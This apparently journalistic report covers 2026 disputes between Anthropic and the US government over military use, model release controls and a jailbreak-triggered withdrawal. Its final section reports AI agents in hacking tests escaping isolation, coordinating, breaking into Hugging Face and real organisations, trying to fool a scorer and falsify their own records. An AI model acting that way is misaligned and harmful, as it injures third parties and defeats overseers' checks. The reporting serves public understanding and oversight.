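American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits. The Pentagon accepted the limits at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

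That autumn, the Pentagon asked for a new clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, Dario Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

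The two sides were also arguing in public by January 2026. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons in democracies. When they met on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

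Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received formal notice of the designation the same day.

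### What the designation does to a supplier and its customers

In 2010 Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense to exclude suppliers from national security systems, such as computer systems used for intelligence or for commanding troops, and from technology that contractors provide for them. The supplier must pose a supply-chain risk, which the law defines as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Secretary must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

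Under the designation, a software firm that sells the army a planning tool running on Claude would have to replace Claude in the tool, but its marketing department could still use Claude to write brochures. Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, prohibited that use too. Lin found that nothing in the law authorized such a broad ban.

Customers may cut ties even where the law doesn't require it. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the designation, and one partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that, if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. This forecast is uncertain, and Anthropic made it for its own lawsuit. *Anthropic seeks appeals court stay of Pentagon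 supply-chain risk designation* (Pardesi, 2026) quotes a March filing in which the range for lost 2026 revenue began at hundreds of millions of dollars. After Anthropic lost in the appeals court in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using its products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

### Two courts, two answers

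The Pentagon had issued two designations, one under the 2010 law and one under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Each law has its own route to court, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington on 9 March. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. In April, the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore couldn't enter new defence contracts but could keep its contracts with other agencies, Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

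The two final rulings came a month apart.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The designation under the 2010 law, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The designation under the 2018 law |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Whether Claude posed a risk | The Pentagon had no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model | The Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk |
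| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, by two votes to one |

Both courts agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the government had seriously harmed the company. They disagreed about whether the advocacy had caused the harm. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Judge Gregory Katsas's argument for the majority. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Pentagon acted only when the talks broke down.

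Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The Pentagon had accepted the restrictions for two years without complaint, and Hegseth first threatened the designation after newspapers reported the dispute. The timing doesn't show whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or to its public criticism, because Amodei's statement of 26 February was both. Michael's four-page memo, the only risk analysis behind the designation, is better evidence. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when the company used the talks for publicity and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The memo makes it hard to accept the majority's view that the advocacy played no part, though the Pentagon might also have designated a company that refused quietly.

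The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic responded with evidence that it can't access or change a model after delivery, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government stopped pressing the claim in California and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that Anthropic might hide a flaw in a future model, and that the government could no longer trust the company not to. Any developer could hide a flaw, so this argument applies to Anthropic in particular only if its open refusal suggests secret sabotage, but a company planning sabotage would have had more reason to sign.

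The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the court's finding of "ample support", and the Clearinghouse notes that the majority considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she concluded that the 2018 law did not authorise the Pentagon's action, so she did not need to decide the free-speech question.

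On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any evidence of bad motive (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The court had not announced a decision by mid-November.

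### OpenAI's agreement and the public reaction

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It published three limits, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and the clause on weapons applied only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. Anthropic had wanted its limits to apply even to lawful uses.

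After several days of criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked staff memo quoted by the California court. But because OpenAI planned to run the models on its own cloud service with its own safeguards, it might at least be able to detect or block a forbidden use, which Anthropic could not do.

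Some users objected to OpenAI's deal immediately. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that on 28 February, the day after the announcement, American deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% from the previous day. It estimated that American downloads of Claude rose by 51% the same day. Claude also reached the top of Apple's American chart of free apps.

These figures show a sudden reaction but not its size or how long it lasted. If, hypothetically, 20,000 people normally delete ChatGPT in a day, a 295% increase would bring the total to 79,000, a small fraction of the service's hundreds of millions of weekly users. Some of the people who deleted it may have been free users or come back a week later. People may also have downloaded Claude because it was in the news or because they disliked Trump, without trusting Anthropic any more than before.

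Sales figures are also hard to interpret. The government cited reports from April and June of Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that the designation had not harmed the company's reputation. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her order had blocked the main measures since late March. The figures also cannot show how many customers came because of Anthropic's refusal and how many came because they liked the product.

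Organised support for Anthropic was broad. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists fifteen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. The fifteen came from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups, former judges, trade groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google, among others. They reflect the views of people with access to lawyers, some with a direct interest in the outcome. The trade groups, for instance, represent contractors that could face the same treatment. One of them, the computer industry association CCIA, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

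### Who should limit military use

The government argued that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. A company's limits on military use can also cause problems at a critical moment. Michael said that Anthropic offered exceptions to its two limits at a meeting in December 2025, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for one. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

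Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But it argued that a developer knows where its own model is likely to fail and may decline to sell it for tasks it can't do safely. This argument is strongest for autonomous weapons, where the question is partly technical. The objection to surveillance is more political, because Claude might do the job very well. Anthropic was asking the government to accept a stricter limit on surveillance than Congress had set.

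These positions conflict less than the dispute suggests. Lin held that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, and Anthropic had offered to leave. If the Pentagon had simply bought from OpenAI, the military would have kept its freedom of action and Anthropic would have kept its two limits. The harder disagreement is whether the government may also penalise a supplier for refusing. If it may, a company can keep its own limits only as long as officials tolerate them. But if every leading developer refused the same use, the companies would in effect be setting military policy. Congress could avoid both outcomes by writing the limits into law, which would bind the Pentagon regardless of its suppliers' views.

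### The price of refusing

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of sincerity than most of its promises. Hegseth had named the penalty two days earlier, so the company knew it was risking a lot of money, and a company that cared only about sales would probably have signed. But on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic had dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Its conduct on weapons and surveillance is therefore a poor guide to whether it would pause.

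Anthropic's refusal seems to have pleased some consumers and many of the people who write briefs and open letters, but it lost the company the Pentagon's approval. The department reaffirmed its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*). OpenAI gained a military customer but lost some users.

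Other parts of the government made their own decisions. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model, and news reports cited by Lin said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it. Still, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two strongest models for several weeks in June. Officials wanted Anthropic's technology even while calling the company a threat. A smaller developer with a less useful model would have had much less bargaining power and could expect to face worse consequences for the same refusal.

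## Restricted release and forced withdrawal of Anthropic's strongest models

Claude Mythos Preview was the model that interested White House officials in April 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and said it did not plan to make it generally available. A misconfigured website had already exposed a draft of the announcement, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*.

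Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but it understands code well enough to find weaknesses in software and work out how an attacker could use them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model, working almost entirely without human guidance, found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times.

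Anthropic chose to release the model only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. They could then repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

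The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest version and then released larger ones in stages. Some researchers called this hype. OpenAI released the full model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Dario Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper while at OpenAI. OpenAI lost no sales by holding back GPT-2, which was not a product, whereas Anthropic did give up sales. Outsiders could also check much of what Anthropic said by examining the repaired software, while OpenAI's warning was a forecast of how people would behave.

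### Caution or advertisement

Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how much revenue it expected to give up, but the terms suggest that the amount was modest. It promised participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The $100 million is a retail value, so the cost to Anthropic was probably lower. It is about 0.01% of the $965 billion at which investors valued the company by June. Once participants used up their credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, so the free use was also a trial offer to some of the largest buyers of AI.

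The public waited nine weeks, until 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built safeguards good enough for general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. It had doubled the staff working on them in the month before the launch, so the safeguards may have been nearly finished when it wrote this. But outsiders can't tell from these statements whether the safeguards had reached Anthropic's standard or Anthropic had lowered the standard to meet its launch date.

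The restricted release is a weak signal in Spence's sense, because a careless company might well have accepted a nine-week delay in exchange for the attention. But the model's hacking ability was real. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel patched the flaws that Anthropic described publicly. For many flaws that were still open, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a code computed from a text that keeps the text secret but lets anyone check later that it hasn't been changed. By Anthropic's count, partners using the model themselves found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. All of this supports Anthropic's account of what the model could do, but it is weaker evidence that selling the model openly would have led to serious attacks.

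The restriction made the model more desirable, whether or not Anthropic intended this. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that foreign governments and businesses clamoured for access so that they could secure their own software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American response, largely because of the threat to the financial system. Relations with Washington seemed to be improving only weeks after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Banks now had a strong reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic if they wanted to find their own weaknesses before criminals did. Anthropic's warning about the model could be both cautious and good advertising, because large customers wanted the model only if the warning was true.

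### Amodei's essay and Anthropic's framework

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued in early June that laws requiring only disclosure, such as SB 53, were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported such laws in 2025 because it thought the risks were still too vague for precise rules, and Amodei took Mythos Preview as proof that this had changed. He wants the United States to regulate frontier models much as it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each model, and the government could block or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable. He rejected the popular industry idea that AI needs "better marketing" and wrote that people worry because they see that the risks are real.

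Anthropic (2026) published a framework with the details at the same time. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Within six months of the law's passage, each would also have to start using an independent evaluator with access to its strongest models and unredacted reports. The evaluator would publish a review and could criticise the company freely, but could not reveal confidential information. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, Anthropic suggested that government agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, particularly when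 the stakes are high.

Anthropic was less definite about the power to block a model and offered several options. An agency could fine a developer, forbid it to release more models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could let the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. They could also require it to go to court first. These powers still go far beyond what Anthropic wanted in 2024, when it asked California to leave the content of safety plans to developers and rely mainly on liability after a disaster.

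Under the framework, Congress should also override state AI laws only if it passes federal rules at least as strict as the strongest measures Anthropic proposed, and only on the subjects those rules cover, such as testing for catastrophic risk. States would keep their other AI laws, and complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. This condition is demanding but flexible, because Anthropic left open which blocking powers the federal law should contain.

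### The June order and the withdrawal

President Trump took a smaller step on 2 June, in an executive order that dealt mainly with hacking. He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The agencies also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, a summary by the law firm McDermott. Developers of such a model may give the government up to 30 days' access before they share the model with other trusted partners (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The original proposal was 90 days. The public may still wait longer than 30 days because the partners usually get the model first, as Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes.

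The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump couldn't lawfully have created one without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Ten days later, his administration relied on export control law.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the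 model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat, while an official described hours of talks that morning. In both accounts, Anthropic did not withdraw the model when the government first asked.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. Secretary Howard Lutnick now required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

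Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process. The table compares the letter with the process in Anthropic's framework.

| | Anthropic's framework | The withdrawal of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for acting | A listed violation, such as an independent evaluator's finding of significant risk | Amazon's report and officials' own view of the danger |
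| Who decides | An agency, possibly only with a court's approval | The Commerce Secretary |
| Other developers | The same standard for every model of equal ability | Officials said no rival's model was as capable as Mythos |
| How the company can respond | A fast review by a court | Anthropic negotiated with officials |

Rozenshtein (2026) observed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Under these rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, as it had done to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein considered this legal basis plausible but incomplete. A customer who uses Claude over the internet never receives the model's weights, so it isn't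 clear that such use is an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI was more critical and told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

### The government's case for acting

Officials had reason to worry because Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and only its safeguards kept the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. Within three days of the launch, a company with strong financial reasons to protect Anthropic told officials that someone could get past those safeguards. Officials couldn't immediately tell whether this was a small gap or the first sign of a large one. Waiting might expose banks and power grids to attack, which would be worse than Anthropic losing some weeks of sales to an unnecessary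 withdrawal.

Officials also had doubts about who was using the restricted models. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off the company's access when asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware) mentions reports that a Chinese group had also gained access. These concerns are a better explanation than Amazon's jailbreak for why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use.

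The technical case was weaker. David Sacks, still an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak could help someone get a cyber weapon working. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, another security expert, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested the same tasks on older and weaker models, and that all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

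Press reports said officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible with current methods. A government may still reasonably withdraw a model over a jailbreak, but it needs to judge how much new harm the jailbreak makes possible. Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times beforehand, and a source close to the company said the officials had not objected.

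Anthropic found it harder to defend itself because it had spent two months publicising the dangers of Mythos, and now had to argue that a hole in the safeguards around nearly the same model was harmless. The two claims could both be true, but only someone who understood the details of the jailbreak could see why. According to The AI Daily Brief, Sacks accused the company of marketing Mythos as a cyber weapon.

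### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The administration lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July, after 19 days.

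Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless programming requests more often, and Fable 5 passed these to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, its customers got a worse product and very little extra safety. The company reported that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, rapid warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

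OpenAI received similar treatment with less conflict. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. PYMNTS reported that the administration had pressed for the limit and approved the partners. Twelve days later, Axios reported that officials had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release.

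### Release by permission

An American developer still needs no formal permission to release a model, but releasing one without asking would be a large risk, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues. The centre is close to the Democrats, but the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached much the same conclusion and called the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". In October, Adam Conner, who wrote the centre's analysis, noted on the legal site Lawfare that the administration still had not released the voluntary framework it had reportedly finished in early August (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

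The steps below come from the June order and from what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. No published rule requires a company to take all of them.

| What a developer has to do in practice | Where the step comes from | What remains undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether the model is a "covered frontier model" | The order's voluntary framework | The threshold, which is classified |
| Let the government test it for up to 30 days | The same framework | What counts as passing; whether foreign governments may also have early access |
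| Agree on the first users | The order; the GPT-5.6 release | How officials decide whom to accept |
| Wait for consent to a public release | The GPT-5.6 release | Who decides, on what grounds and by when |
| Fix any jailbreak that alarms officials, or withdraw the model | The letter of 12 June | How serious a jailbreak has to be |

Some of this secrecy is sensible. A published hacking test could show attackers what the models can do, and developers could train their models to do well on it. But the administration could keep the test secret and still publish deadlines, the grounds for refusing a release and a way to appeal. In early September the non-profit Protect Democracy went to court to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

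A developer that doesn't know the criteria for approval can't tell how much improving its safeguards will help. Suppose a month of work on safeguards raises its chance of quick approval from 70% to 75%, while the same month spent winning over officials raises it to 85%. A company in a hurry will spend the month on the officials. If the government published a standard and applied it to everyone, friendly relations with officials would matter less and the developer would gain more from making the model safer.

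Anthropic's relations with the administration seem to have mattered in June. Amodei, whom Trump's advisers disliked, took a hands-off role in the talks with Commerce while his co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick. People familiar with the talks said this reduced friction (Fortune, 2026), although changing the negotiator does not make a model safer. Pete Hegseth, who had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon's supply chain, publicly celebrated the export controls. One person told Axios that the lasting effect would be that "companies will not screw with the White House".

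OpenAI's experience suggests that good relations with the government offer only limited protection. Altman sat beside Trump at the G7 summit in France on 17 June, and nine days later OpenAI still had to restrict GPT-5.6. It complained that the government's reviews were unsustainable. But officials made a request to OpenAI, whereas they issued an order to Anthropic, and OpenAI never had to withdraw a model customers were already using. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic and cooperated before its launch. Without seeing the criteria, outsiders can't tell whether officials treated OpenAI more gently because its model was less dangerous, because it cooperated earlier or because they liked the company better.

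## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and its disclosure

The US government reviewed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, which their developers wanted to sell. The most alarming incident of the summer began inside OpenAI's research systems and mostly involved a model the company never intended to release.

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by giving a set of exercises called ExploitGym to tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that work through a task over many steps on their own. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without the internet. Although no person had told them to, some got around both restrictions, began to exchange messages and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and had no part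 in the test. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took credentials, and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face found the intrusion and stopped it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't yet know whose model was responsible. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

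The earlier dates below come from OpenAI's later reports.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to similar activity in an ExploitGym run; they advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After agents overload an internal service, OpenAI opens a security investigation; it resumes testing on 7 July |
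| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish separate reports |

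Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told the victim the same day and the public the next day. But its staff had seen warning signs on three occasions before the attack. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of these signs "should have triggered an earlier response", but in a technical report published the same day it wrote only that they "could have". Neither its first statement nor its August summary mentions telling a government, though OpenAI may have done so privately.

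OpenAI also had little chance of keeping its role secret. When it contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI's prompt admission is therefore weak evidence that it would admit to something nobody else could trace to it.

### OpenAI's first account and METR's corrections

OpenAI (2026) announced the incident under a headline about working with Hugging Face to address it. It called the attack "unprecedented", included a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, and invited security teams to apply for access to its models. It said its models had been "hyperfocused" on the test and had broken in to steal the solutions. It did not say how many agents were involved or mention the message board or the missed warnings. It described the more capable of the two models involved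 as "pre-release". A week later, OpenAI said this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

Some of these gaps are understandable in a statement written a day after the discovery. The victim went public first, and the full story made OpenAI look careless. This makes it hard to believe the suspicion of some commentators, reported by the legal news service Out-Law, that the incident was a stunt to show off the models' power. But OpenAI did use its apology to promote its models to security teams.

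Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Until then, people had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research prototype and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the model OpenAI was selling.

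METR also corrected the account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, finding that they mainly wanted to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any exercise, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained them nothing. A model that works to deceive an automatic check is more worrying than one that copies answers, because developers use such checks to decide whether a model is safe. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small, successful trials of this in about 7% of the records it assessed.

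The exercises made cheating more likely. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among the 198 of 898 exercises that none of its models had ever solved. Some agents refused to join in, and one called the attack "clearly unethical".

### What METR could and could not see

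The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, which lasted two days, and initially supplied about 285 transcripts of what each agent did and reasoned. After METR noted that its data was incomplete, OpenAI invited it back and gave it a much broader set. METR eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

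Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR saw no clear case of lying but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. METR also couldn't run experiments on the research prototype, which OpenAI had locked away.

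METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover the first warnings in May, the agents' later breach of OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response, or whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern. METR's report is good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how it handled the warnings.

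In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't published the instructions it gave the agents. METR didn't publish them in full either, but it reported that the instructions clearly told each agent to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. In the most serious, a model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular,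 the outside firm that ran the test environment. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July, began notifying the victims on 27 July and told the public on 30 July.

The two victims that Anthropic had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for much longer than OpenAI, so its disclosure is better evidence of candour. But it still presented the facts in its own favour. It listed four differences from OpenAI's case and called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the test set-up more than the models. Yet Claude Opus 4.7 had carried on attacking after recognising that its target was real. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed two faults in the models. They had explained away evidence that they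 were on the real internet, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Anthropic's first search had also missed a case. SecurityWeek reported that, while gathering material for a METR investigation, Anthropic found a batch of overlooked transcripts that revealed a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no more break-ins, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The prospect of an outside investigation had improved Anthropic's disclosure before METR published anything.

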